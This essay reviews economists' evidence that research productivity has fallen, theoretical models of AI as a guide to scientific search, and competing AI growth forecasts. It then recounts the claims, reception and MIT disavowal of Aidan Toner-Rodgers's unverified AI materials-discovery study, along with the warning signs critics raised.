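# Does AI raise research productivity? Economists' evidence and the disavowed Toner-Rodgers study

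## How economists measure research productivity, and why they say it has fallen

Research productivity is the growth that research produces divided by research effort. Economists care about this ratio because, over the long run, rising incomes depend mostly on new ideas, such as better seeds, denser computer chips and new drugs. They usually track the effect of ideas through total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a factory produces more with the same workers and machines, its total factor productivity has risen. Total factor productivity growth in the advanced economies began to slow about fifty years ago, according to the magazine Asterisk, while research spending kept rising.

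If AI does part of the work of research, or points researchers towards the candidates most likely to succeed, the same number of people might produce more growth. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released a paper that claimed to show something like this in a working laboratory. MIT disavowed the paper six months later. That claim and the better-documented ones made since are hard to judge without knowing how research productivity was changing before AI. Economists usually say it had been falling for decades.

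### What the ratio contains

Most of the debate starts from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is the effective number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues mostly estimate it by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a skilled worker, so that higher salaries alone don't count as more research. If effort doubles and growth stays at 2% a year, research productivity has halved.

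The economists count ideas in an odd way, defining one idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage. A 2% gain takes one extra bushel an acre when a field yields 50, but three when it yields 150. Their finding is therefore strictly about percentage growth, as they acknowledge. In the working-paper version of the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) say that a more accurate title would in some ways be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

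They chose this unit because growth theory uses it. A knowledge production function is an equation that relates the flow of new ideas to existing knowledge and the number of researchers. In the version that Paul Romer made standard in 1990, with A for the stock of knowledge, S for the number of researchers and α for a constant,

new ideas per year = α × S × A

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of α × S, which makes research productivity simply α. This has a strong implication. A fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a steady rate for ever, and a permanent subsidy that adds researchers raises the growth rate permanently. Bloom and colleagues set out to test whether α really is constant. (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl later built their models of AI-guided research on a function of the same family.)

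### The evidence

Chip density is their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or around 35% growth a year. To measure research effort, they collected the R&D spending of more than 35 companies. For conglomerates such as IBM, they counted only part of that spending, based on the share of the company's patents that were for semiconductors. A doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year.

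They repeated the exercise wherever they could find both an output and an input.

| Case | Output | Research effort | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Growth in total factor productivity | Investment in R&D, software and other intellectual property | 1930–2015 | −5.1% |
| Computer chips | Growth in transistors per chip | R&D of semiconductor firms | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
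| Corn | Growth in yield per acre | Public and private crop R&D | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% |
| Cotton | Growth in yield per acre | Public and private crop R&D | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% |
| New drugs | Number of new compounds approved in the US | Drug companies' R&D | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Cancer | Falls in mortality | Publications, or clinical trials only | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% |
| Heart disease | Falls in mortality | Publications, or clinical trials only | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% |
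| Listed firms | Growth in sales | Each firm's own R&D | Three decades | −11.1% |

Each crop has two figures, one counting only R&D on the seed and the other also counting R&D on protecting the plant from pests and weeds. On the wider definition, cotton research became more productive, which is an exception to the abstract's claim of a decline "everywhere we look". Productivity in cancer research also rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. In drug discovery, it had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, so the overall drop by 2014 was fivefold.

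Bloom and colleagues also used data on publicly traded firms to check whether their case studies were typical. Among the 469 firms they could follow over three decades, average research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. Productivity did not fall at about one firm in eight. The sample includes only firms that reported R&D, and only decades in which their sales grew, but dropping the sales condition changes the result very little.

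For the economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The second figure is easy to misread, because most of the decline reflects the rise in effort rather than slower growth. Growth in total factor productivity is research effort multiplied by research productivity, so growth at the end of the period was 23/41, or about 0.56, of what it was at the start, a fall by a factor of only about 1.8. From the 1980s to the 2000s, growth did not fall at all on these figures, yet measured research productivity still fell by a factor of 1.7, only because the economy was spending more on research.

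The size of the measured decline depends partly on how researchers are counted. The method estimates research effort by dividing R&D spending by the average graduate wage. If universities now admit less talented students, that wage understates what a researcher of constant quality costs, and the method overstates the growth in effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in their *Online Appendix*, repeated the analysis with a wage that grows one percentage point a year faster, and the aggregate decline shrank from 5.1% to 4.1% a year. Dividing R&D by GDP per person instead gave 4.4%. Counting researchers across the rich countries, or adding China and Russia, left the decline about as large or made it larger. According to the blog Nintil, a later study by Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and reached a similar result.

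So the basic fact looks secure. Clancy reviewed the many responses for the OECD in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and found considerable consensus about what the data show, despite the heated debate. People mostly disagree about what the fact means.

### Whether exponential growth is a fair yardstick

The economic historian Brad DeLong objected early on, in *Must-Read* (2017). After 25 doublings, he pointed out, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors as the first. He saw no reason to be surprised that it takes 25 times as many researchers (the draft he was reading said 25; the published figure is 18). Measured as transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen more than a millionfold. DeLong complained that economists treat exponential growth as the natural baseline because exponential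 models are easy to write down.

In the working paper, Bloom and colleagues give two reasons for using exponential growth as the baseline. The first is that a large class of growth models assumes it, and they are testing those models. The second is that exponential growth is what people care about, in living standards as much as in seed yields. The first reason is sound but narrow, because evidence against those models doesn't settle whether ideas are actually getting harder to find. The second matters more to anyone asking whether incomes will keep rising by 2% a year, since that is exponential growth. Neither reason supports the popular reading that scientists have become less inventive.

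They also put a number on how fast ideas get harder to find, and it takes some of the sting out of DeLong's example. Following an approach that Charles Jones, one of the four, introduced in 1995, they let research productivity fall as knowledge accumulates:

growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S

The larger β is, the faster returns diminish. To estimate it, they divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in A. For chips, that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, so each doubling of chip density requires about 15% more researchers than the last. For the whole economy, it is roughly 5% divided by 1.5%, so β is above 3, and each doubling of total factor productivity multiplies the researchers needed by more than eight. Although chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, they are the field where ideas get harder to find most slowly. Research productivity there fell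 quickly in calendar time because firms added many researchers and chip density grew rapidly.

In this version of the equation, steady growth requires a growing number of researchers, and the growth rate of knowledge settles at the growth rate of effort divided by β. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to hold growth constant. Alex Tabarrok concluded from an early draft of their paper, in Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation*, that growth has to slow once the supply of researchers runs out. He also named AI as a possible escape, because people can create AI systems faster and at far lower cost than they can raise and educate new researchers.

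### Ideas, or what happens to them afterwards

That hope assumes that growth is limited by a shortage of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first released through the US Census Bureau in 2025. The paper covers all US private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021, matched to their patents. They find the same pattern as Bloom and colleagues, with R&D roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed flat, but they dispute the inference that ideas have become harder to find. Dividing growth by research effort combines two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth, and the ratio would fall if either became less productive.

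They test the links separately, using patents as a measure of ideas. Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among publicly listed companies, the group Bloom and colleagues studied, patents per dollar fell, but those companies' share of all patents also fell, from 63% to 55%. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 10% later obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, the increase was 4.6%.

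The second link, between patents and growth, didn't weaken either. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years increased its sales per worker 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster at the end. After allowing for firms' patents, size and age, Fort and colleagues found that the growth firms had in common declined. They can't say why, but one suspicion is that ideas now spread less from firm to firm, perhaps because very large companies have become better at keeping their ideas from rivals.

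Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, find that the return on a marginal dollar of manufacturing R&D rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. But so did rivalry, and they conclude that research results must have been going out of date faster. By their account, firms find plenty of ideas but lose the benefit sooner.

The paper by Fort and colleagues probably damages the original claim less than its title suggests. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, whereas a patent can raise it by any percentage. Patents per research dollar can therefore rise while percentage growth per dollar falls, if each patent adds a smaller fraction to a larger stock. Fort and colleagues link growth in a firm's patent stock to growth in its sales per worker, so as the stock grows, the firm needs more patents each year to get the same boost.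 They acknowledge that an extra research dollar need not raise the growth rate of ideas, that many ideas never become patents, and that their estimates are not causal. Still, they have made it much harder to read falling growth per researcher as proof that laboratories are getting worse at their work, because it can fall for reasons unrelated to laboratories.

This distinction matters for AI. If low output per researcher is holding back growth, AI systems that act as additional researchers address the problem directly. If the problem is how ideas spread and reach the market, producing more of them will help less. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises this second possibility, citing Fort and colleagues (one of whom, Goldschlag, works at the group, a US think tank). Studies of AI inside a laboratory can count compounds, patents or prototypes, but these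 measure the production of ideas, not whether they spread or reach the market.

Even there, comparing laboratories that use AI with those that don't isn't enough to show what AI does, because early adopters may already have more money or better scientists and would have pulled ahead anyway. Economists call this selection bias. Fort and colleagues face a version of it, since more productive firms may both spend more on R&D and get more patents from each dollar. They compare each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms but not the effects of other changes that happen at the same time. If a laboratory buys an AI system in the same year that it hires a brilliant chemist, researchers comparing its output before and after would credit the software with the chemist's work. A randomised rollout avoids this problem. Every group eventually receives the tool, but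 chance decides which groups go first, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. With enough groups, the early and late ones should be alike on average in talent, funding and everything else, including things nobody recorded, so researchers can attribute a gap that opens between them to the tool. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have data from such a rollout.

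## Models of AI as a guide to the search for new ideas

Economists had a theory of how AI might help a laboratory well before anyone claimed to have data on the question. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl developed much of this theory in papers written between 2018 and 2026. They treat AI as a way to predict which ideas are worth trying, and ask how better predictions would affect the flow of discoveries. Their papers model research rather than measure it. The equations show what would follow if research worked in a certain way, and the economists pick parameter values for illustration.

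### Ideas as combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, start from an old view in economics that new ideas are combinations of existing ones. Twenty existing ideas can be combined in about a million ways and thirty in over a billion, but nearly all of these combinations are useless. On this view, the hard part of research is knowing which few to try.

Researchers can only combine what they have access to. If the world's stock of knowledge is A, each researcher can draw on A^φ pieces of it, where φ lies between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.5, a researcher commands 10 pieces when the stock is 100 and 100 pieces when it is 10,000, so the share falls from 10% to 1%. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. The number of combinations open to one researcher is then Z = 2^(A^φ), and the knowledge production function turns combinations into discoveries:

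new ideas per year = k × S^λ × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

S is the number of researchers, as before, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. θ, the parameter that matters most for AI, stands for fishing out and complexity. A higher θ means that researchers can search more of the space of combinations. As θ approaches zero, they can search very little of it, and the last term shrinks to the logarithm of Z. In that limit, with k set to 1, a researcher with 20 elements produces 13.9 units of new ideas and one with 30 produces 20.8, or 50% more. At θ = 0.1 the figures are 30 and 70, so a small improvement in searching makes extra knowledge much more valuable.

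The logarithmic case brings back the standard equation, because the logarithm of Z is just A^φ times a constant:

new ideas per year = constant × S^λ × A^φ

If φ and λ both equal 1, this is Romer's function. If φ is below 1, it is Jones's version, which Bloom and colleagues also used, writing β for 1 − φ.

A search tool that finds relevant papers raises φ, because each researcher can access more of the stock of knowledge. In the model, this raises growth permanently. The long-run growth rate is λn / (1 − φ), where n is population growth, so if λ is 1 and n is 1%, moving φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. A tool that predicts which combinations will work, such as Atomwise's software for finding drug molecules, raises θ instead. Growth then speeds up for a while and returns to its old rate, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ drifts back to zero as the number of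 combinations grows too large for any technology to handle.

They say they assume this because growth would eventually accelerate without limit if θ stayed even slightly above zero, and they think that would break any reasonable growth model. The model therefore can't settle whether AI will cause explosive growth, since the answer depends on their assumption about θ.

The permanent gain from better access also looks doubtful. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β above 3 for the whole US economy, which implies a φ of about −2. That is far outside the range the model allows, and φ can't sensibly be read as access to knowledge at that value. The gain would also be smaller, since raising φ by 0.1 from there would lift long-run growth only from 0.33% to 0.34%.

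Better prediction also increases the benefit of working in teams. Two researchers who each know ten elements, with no overlap, have about a thousand possible combinations each, but about a million if they pool their knowledge. At θ = 0.1 they produce 10 units each alone and 30 together, while at θ = 0 pooling gains them nothing. The parameter η, the chance that an organiser knows any given researcher, sets how easily teams form. Raising η makes teams larger, and the gain from larger teams grows with θ.

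### Testing the best bets first

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023, published in *Research Policy* in 2024), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl built a model closer to laboratory practice. They replaced the space of all ideas with a fixed space of designs, such as the candidate molecules for a drug, and assigned a cost to every test.

They call the method prioritised search. A predictive model estimates each candidate's probability of success. The scientist tests the candidates in order, from most to least likely, until one succeeds or the next one's chance is too low to justify the cost of a test. If a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $20,000, the scientist stops when the chance drops below 2%.

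Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, then gives the search's chance of success and average number of tests. The search "survives" until its first success. Suppose the top three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 10%, and the laboratory gives up after three failures. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 31.5%, so the search succeeds 68.5% of the time. The laboratory always runs the first test, runs the second 50% of the time and runs the third 35% of the time, for an average of 1.85 tests. A better predictive model raises the chances near the top of the list, so success becomes more likely and usually comes sooner.

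A hypothetical example shows how much depends on testing. A laboratory wants to find at least one good material among 1,000 candidates, 10 of which are good. An AI system places all 10 in its top 100, in no particular order.

| Tests | Chance of success, AI's top 100 | Chance of success, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 42% | 5% |
| 20 | 90% | 18% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.9% |

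Five tests with the AI are about as likely to find a good material as fifty without it. A laboratory that can run only one test raises its chance by just 9 percentage points, because the test still fails nine times out of ten. The gain is 72 points at 20 tests, then shrinks, and by 500 tests the AI makes little difference. If every good material is worth having, the AI's lead in the number found keeps growing up to 100 tests. Fifty tests from the AI's list find five good materials on average, compared with 0.5 in random order.

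Agrawal and colleagues describe prediction and testing as complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. The table suggests this holds only up to a point when one success is enough, and much further when successes add up. The table also favors the AI, because the model assumes the predicted probabilities are correct, and researchers in a real laboratory don't know whether they are. If the system had left five of the ten good materials out of its top 100, five tests would find at least one good material only 23% of the time.

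The speed of tests matters as well as their number. If each test takes months, a laboratory has to run many at once and pay for all of them, even when the first would have been enough. With fast tests, it can run one at a time and stop at the first success. Agrawal and colleagues show that laboratories can get stuck with slow tests in large batches, because switching takes investment and reorganisation. They see a possible role for public money, for example to build "self-driving" laboratories in which robots run the tests and the results feed back into the predictive model.

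Agrawal, McHale and Oettl showed in *Superhuman Science* (2022) that better predictions can lead to either more or fewer tests. Both can happen with the same 1,000 materials if the laboratory needs only one success but must choose its whole batch of tests in advance. If a test costs 2% of what a success is worth, no test is worth running without AI, since a random candidate has only a 1% chance of success, but with AI the best batch is 16 tests. If a test costs 0.5%, the laboratory would run 74 tests without AI and only 27 with it, because 27 tests from the AI's list already give a 96% chance of finding a good material.

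Agrawal and colleagues find that when each success adds separate value, better prediction increases testing, provided a test costs more than a random candidate is worth on average. Bottlenecks also do the most harm in this case. Expensive tests reduce the gain from AI, and so do unreliable screens between prediction and the final test. If three screens each wrongly reject a fifth of the good candidates they receive, only about half of the good candidates get through, however well the AI ranked them.

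### Four stages, multiplied or chained

Before there is anything to predict or test, somebody has to ask a question and have an idea about how to answer it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, a book chapter dated March 2026, add these stages. Using Bloom and colleagues' measure, they write

research productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

In their drug example, the question is how to treat a malfunctioning protein that no known drug binds to. The idea is a class of molecules that might work, the design is one specific molecule, and the test shows whether it binds. They measure questions by the chance that a team comes up with one in a given period, ideas by the rate at which the team finds a usable one, designs by the chance that a proposed design passes its test, and tests by the number each scientist can run.

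They expect AI to help most with designs. They cite three conditions from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a problem to suit AI: the space of possibilities is too large to search exhaustively, the goal is clear, and there is enough real or simulated data to train on. Predicting protein shapes, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does, meets all three conditions, while choosing a research question usually does not.

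Multiplying the stages is a strong assumption. If AI makes designs ten times as likely to pass, research productivity rises tenfold, however slow the other stages are. The gains stop only when every design passes. Agrawal and colleagues write at length about bottlenecks, but their formula barely accounts for them, because a weak stage lowers the total without reducing the percentage gain from improving a different stage.

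In a weak-links model it does reduce that gain. Suppose a project has four stages that take a month each. If AI makes the design stage ten times as fast, the project takes 3.1 months instead of four, and the laboratory finishes 29% more projects a year. If design takes no time, it finishes a third more. In the extreme version, where different people handle each stage and every stage can process ten projects a year, speeding up design does not increase output, because the other stages can still process only ten.

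Real laboratories are probably closer to the weak-links end, if only because a list of promising designs is of little use until somebody tests them. The choice of model matters a great deal for growth. If an economy grows at 2% a year with a fixed research effort and AI doubles productivity in the design stage, growth doubles to 4% in the product form, which Agrawal and colleagues would already call transformational. In the four-month version, research output rises by 14% and growth rises to about 2.3%.

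### Why the growth forecasts differ

Agrawal and colleagues open their chapter with two economists who seem to disagree sharply. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add at most 0.55% to total factor productivity and 0.90% to GDP in total over ten years. The productivity bound comes to about 0.05 percentage points a year. Acemoglu counts the tasks that AI takes over from workers and leaves out any revolution in science, which he thinks unlikely within ten years. In a thought experiment the same year, Charles Jones considered how much risk of human extinction would be justified if AI systems innovated by themselves and pushed growth to perhaps 10% a year. He wasn't predicting such growth.

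Part of the gap arises because Acemoglu left out the production of ideas, which Jones put at the centre. But Jones's later forecasts include ideas and are still low because of weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. In the January version, output is only 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40, or about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year in the first two decades and 0.7 in the next two.

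The tasks complement each other, so the slowly improving work that people still do limits the total. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti express this as an elasticity of substitution below one, which means that doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing too little of another. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He also calculates that unlimited automation of all cognitive work, roughly a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. The arithmetic is the same as for the four-month project. If a third of the work no longer takes any resources, the same resources can do one and a half times as much.

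History gives the weak-links view some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to a summary of their February talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Yet growth in rich countries hasn't risen sharply.

The March version of their paper carries a warning that the numbers may change, and at least one already has. According to its abstract, capital productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. An earlier abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the difference at 5 points, using a slightly different definition. This difference in growth rates matters because, in their account, the benefit of automation comes from replacing slowly improving people with quickly improving machines.

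The same framework can also produce very fast growth. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, as Bayesian Investor notes in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will arrive earlier than Jones is willing to consider. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. That seems largely right, but the assumed pace of AI must also matter a great deal, since the same framework can yield either 4% growth in total after 20 years or 13% a year by 2040.

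### Whether human judgment stays indispensable

Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Any part of research that stays with people may hold back the rest. Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgment will stay with people and remain hard for AI for about ten years, though they don't rule out that AI will acquire it eventually. By judgment they mean roughly the ability to see what a real or imagined situation implies in practice and whether it is desirable. A scientist uses it to notice that an odd result matters, or to weigh a drug's safety against its effect.

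Some of their evidence is good. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the candidates it picked could bind the gas well enough, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". One of the scientists replied that the aim was to try out techniques rather than to identify new materials conclusively. After AlphaFold arrived, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions. Both cases show that scientists' judgment was still useful with the AI of the time, but they don't show that it will be indispensable in 2036.

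Much of the rest is quotation from philosophers and Einstein, and results on the chapter's most concrete test have been weakening its authors' case. ARC is a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from two or three examples, which they regard as a typical case of forming a hypothesis. In early 2024 leading AI models struggled to get past 9%, but by the end of that year OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5%. Scores fell back to the low single digits on a harder version in 2025, but by January 2026 the best system had reached 54.2%, compared with 60% for an individual person. They report these results in a footnote and predict that some gap will remain across the full range of human judgment.

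Their prediction about mathematics has proved less accurate. They wrote that researchers would still have to supply the high-level intuition behind a proof, but AI systems have since proved major open conjectures. Mathematics is a favourable case for AI, though, because the goal is clear and software can check a finished proof, whereas a chemist has to make the material and measure it.

So the assumption looks too strong as a general claim about research. It is more plausible for choosing questions and deciding which candidates deserve an expensive test. The chapter's main conclusion, that AI will assist scientists without replacing them, is not evidence for the assumption, because the conclusion largely follows from it. A laboratory could test part of the assumption by giving many scientists the same AI-ranked list of candidates and checking whether those who override the ranking find more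 successful candidates than those who follow it.

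## The Toner-Rodgers paper: its claims, its reception and MIT's disavowal

Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, claimed to have data from an experiment at a large American company. The company had supposedly given more than a thousand scientists an AI tool that proposed new materials, and the scientists had to decide which proposals were worth making. Nobody has shown that this experiment took place, so the paper's numbers are not evidence about AI. They still matter because economists, journalists and officials relied on them for about six months.

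### What Toner-Rodgers claimed

The company, which he didn't name, supposedly began rolling out the tool in May 2022 after a short pilot. It had 1,018 scientists in 221 teams, and it chose at random which teams got the tool first. The first wave had 404 scientists, the second 419 and the third 195, with about six months between waves. Toner-Rodgers said he had the laboratory's records from May 2020 to June 2024.

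By Toner-Rodgers's account, a scientist would enter the properties a new material should have, such as how much it bends light, and the tool would generate compounds likely to have them. He described the tool as a set of graph neural networks, which represent a material as a network of atoms and bonds. The neural networks supposedly learned first from known structures, then from the properties that mattered for a particular use, and finally from the laboratory's own tests of the compounds they generated.

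A material counted as discovered once the laboratory added it to a database of compounds fit for use in products. He claimed these effects:

| Outcome | Claimed effect of the tool |
|---|---|
| New materials | +44% |
| Patent filings | +39% |
| Product prototypes | +17% |
| Prototypes per dollar of research spending | +13% to +15% |
| Average quality of materials, on an overall index | +9% |
| Share of prototypes that began a new product line | From 13% to about 16% |
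| New materials, top tenth of scientists | +81% |
| New materials, bottom third of scientists | Little change |

Before the tool arrived, the average scientist supposedly found about 0.43 materials a year, so a 44% gain would be roughly one extra material per scientist every five years. The gains in materials and patents took five or six months to appear, and the gain in prototypes took more than a year. Of these figures, prototypes per dollar is the closest to a measure of research productivity, and it rose far less than the widely reported 44%.

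To explain the gains, Toner-Rodgers used what he said were 1.6 million entries from the scientists' work logs. He had Claude 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sort them into idea generation, judgment and experimentation. He claimed that the AI tool automated 57% of the idea-generation tasks and that scientists spent the time they saved evaluating its suggestions. By his account, those with good judgment picked out the promising compounds, while the others wasted money testing bad ones. He estimated each scientist's skills from the steps they had worked on before the rollout. He reported that a scientist one standard deviation better at judgment gained 14.8 percentage points more from the tool, but that the same advantage in idea generation added only 3.5 points.

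Toner-Rodgers claimed that 82% of the scientists who answered a survey were less satisfied with their work, because it had become less creative and made less use of their skills. Only 447 of the 1,018 scientists responded. He also claimed that the company dismissed 3% of its researchers in the last month of the data, mainly people with weak judgment.

### Why economists believed it

Economists already had evidence from staggered rollouts of AI to programmers and customer-service agents, but not to scientists in a working laboratory. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have the first causal evidence from such a laboratory, and to have ruled out selection bias through random assignment.

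The results also fitted existing theory closely. In the paper, AI proposed candidates and experts chose among them, much as in Agrawal and colleagues' model of prioritised search, and the gains depended on the experts' judgment. Toner-Rodgers suggested that a bottleneck might explain the smaller gain in prototypes. He also reported that the laboratory's output per scientist had fallen by 4% over the preceding five years, a small version of the decline that Bloom and colleagues had measured. In hindsight, this fit was a poor reason to believe him, since anyone who had read the theory could have made up results to match it.

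The paper contradicted the views of Toner-Rodgers's two best-known supporters. *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive* (Lahart, 2024), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that Daron Acemoglu doubted AI would do much for productivity, while David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, hoped it would reduce inequality. Acemoglu said of the paper, "It's fantastic," and Autor said, "I was floored," but neither changed his mind about AI.

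A gain of 44% didn't sound outlandish either. A reader commenting on the forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent* pointed out that companies selling machine learning to materials laboratories had claimed for about a decade that it cut the number of experiments needed by 50–70%. These claims were partly marketing, but they made the paper seem to confirm what people in the field already believed.

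The paper spread quickly. In November 2024 the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024). That month Toner-Rodgers also presented the work at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress, according to Dugan and Lahart's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (2025) in the Wall Street Journal. In early December, Nature's news item *A firm randomly assigned its scientists AI* (2024) described it to scientists as a controlled study. Futurism later noted that The Atlantic had covered it too.

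On 27 March 2025 the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, used the paper as one of three examples in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025). Five days later Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited it in *The transformative power of AI* (2025) as evidence that high performers gain most from AI in complex work. She also supported this argument with studies of entrepreneurs and investors. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used the paper to argue that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, could arrive by 2030.

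### How the paper came apart

By then, MIT had been privately reviewing the paper for weeks. The doubts began with Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. He thought the technology was too good for the time when it was supposedly in use. Dugan and Lahart report that he knew of only two American materials companies with large numbers of scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Autor and Acemoglu to question the paper's "academic integrity".

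They began to investigate, but this wasn't yet public. On 10 January, Daniel (2025) wrote in *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, a news item on an MIT website, that both professors had "raved about" the research.

On 31 January Corning filed a complaint about the domain name corningresearch.com with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that rules on domain disputes. Whoever controls such a name can send emails or publish web pages that seem to come from the company. WIPO found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the name. He never responded to the complaint, and Corning won control of the domain.

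In February Autor and Acemoglu took the case to MIT's Committee on Discipline, which reviewed it confidentially. Confidentiality protects accused students who may be innocent, but here it also meant that the Congressional Research Service and Lagarde had no warning about the paper. Toner-Rodgers presented it at an online workshop of the Materials Research Society on 5 March.

MIT made its first public statement about the paper on 16 May, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). It said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and that the author was no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor said in a joint statement that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. They said they had gone public because the paper was influencing forecasts of AI's effects on science even though no journal had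 published it.

MIT also asked arXiv, the online archive where Toner-Rodgers had posted the paper, to mark it as withdrawn. MIT understood that only an author could request a withdrawal and had told him to do so, but he hadn't. arXiv withdrew the paper anyway on 20 May.

No journal ever published the paper, so the many people who have called this a retraction were using the word loosely. A journal retracts an article that it has published. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. His website said the editors had invited him to "revise and resubmit", which means they wanted changes before deciding whether to publish it. A commenter objected to the word "retracted" in the title of the forum post, which appeared before arXiv had acted.

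The paper's withdrawal did not automatically correct the documents that already cited it. The Congressional Research Service removed the study in an update dated 16 May and explained why in a note. The European Central Bank's online text of Lagarde's speech still cited the paper in July 2026, with no warning to readers.

### The warning signs

Many of the paper's problems were visible to someone who knew how materials research works. On the day of MIT's statement, a materials scientist listed many of them in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on The BS Detector. The post begins with the laboratory. Very few companies have over a thousand people working on materials discovery alone, and fewer still spread them so evenly across unrelated fields. Toner-Rodgers put 32% of the scientists in metals and alloys, 25% in biomaterials, 24% in polymers, and 19% in ceramics and glasses. The blogger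 could name only four companies that came close (3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning), and none fitted well. It was also hard to see why a company would run such an expensive experiment on its own staff and then give the results to a first-year doctoral student.

The tool was just as hard to believe. By the May 2022 rollout, the company would have needed a system that could design useful materials in all four fields. The physicist who wrote the forum post doubted that anyone would use the same tool for ceramics, glasses and polymers, and said that computer modelling of glasses was far from ready for such a study. Toner-Rodgers cited a 2024 analysis of 2.2 million crystal structures from Google DeepMind. That analysis found "scant evidence" that any were at once new, credible and useful. His paper implies that an unnamed company had done much better two years earlier without announcing it.

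His measures of quality and novelty made little sense across such different materials. He measured quality by taking the gap between the target and actual values of each property, then combining the gaps into one index. But some properties vary by factors of a million and others by a few per cent, so the properties that vary most can account for almost all of the index. The BS Detector also notes that companies often care more about cost, durability and ease of manufacture, which rarely reduce to one number.

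Toner-Rodgers said he had measured novelty by comparing the positions of atoms in each new crystal with those in more than 150,000 known materials. Such comparisons are difficult even for specialists, and how much a new material typically differs from known ones may vary widely between alloys and polymers. He didn't explain how he had put them on the same scale. The blogger noticed that his graph of similarity scores looked much like one from a study of new drugs that Toner-Rodgers cited, where such a pattern would be more natural. It is also odd that he reported 64% of the materials were crystals when only 51% of the scientists worked on metals, ceramics or glasses, and glasses aren't crystals. Some biomaterials and polymers are crystalline, so this is possible, but he should have explained it.

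Critics also found the results too clean. The paper reported gains in materials, patents, prototypes, quality and novelty, and even the staff dismissals it described supported his argument about judgment. Real experiments usually produce at least one unwelcome result. This is only weak evidence of fraud, though, because honest researchers also tend to highlight what worked.

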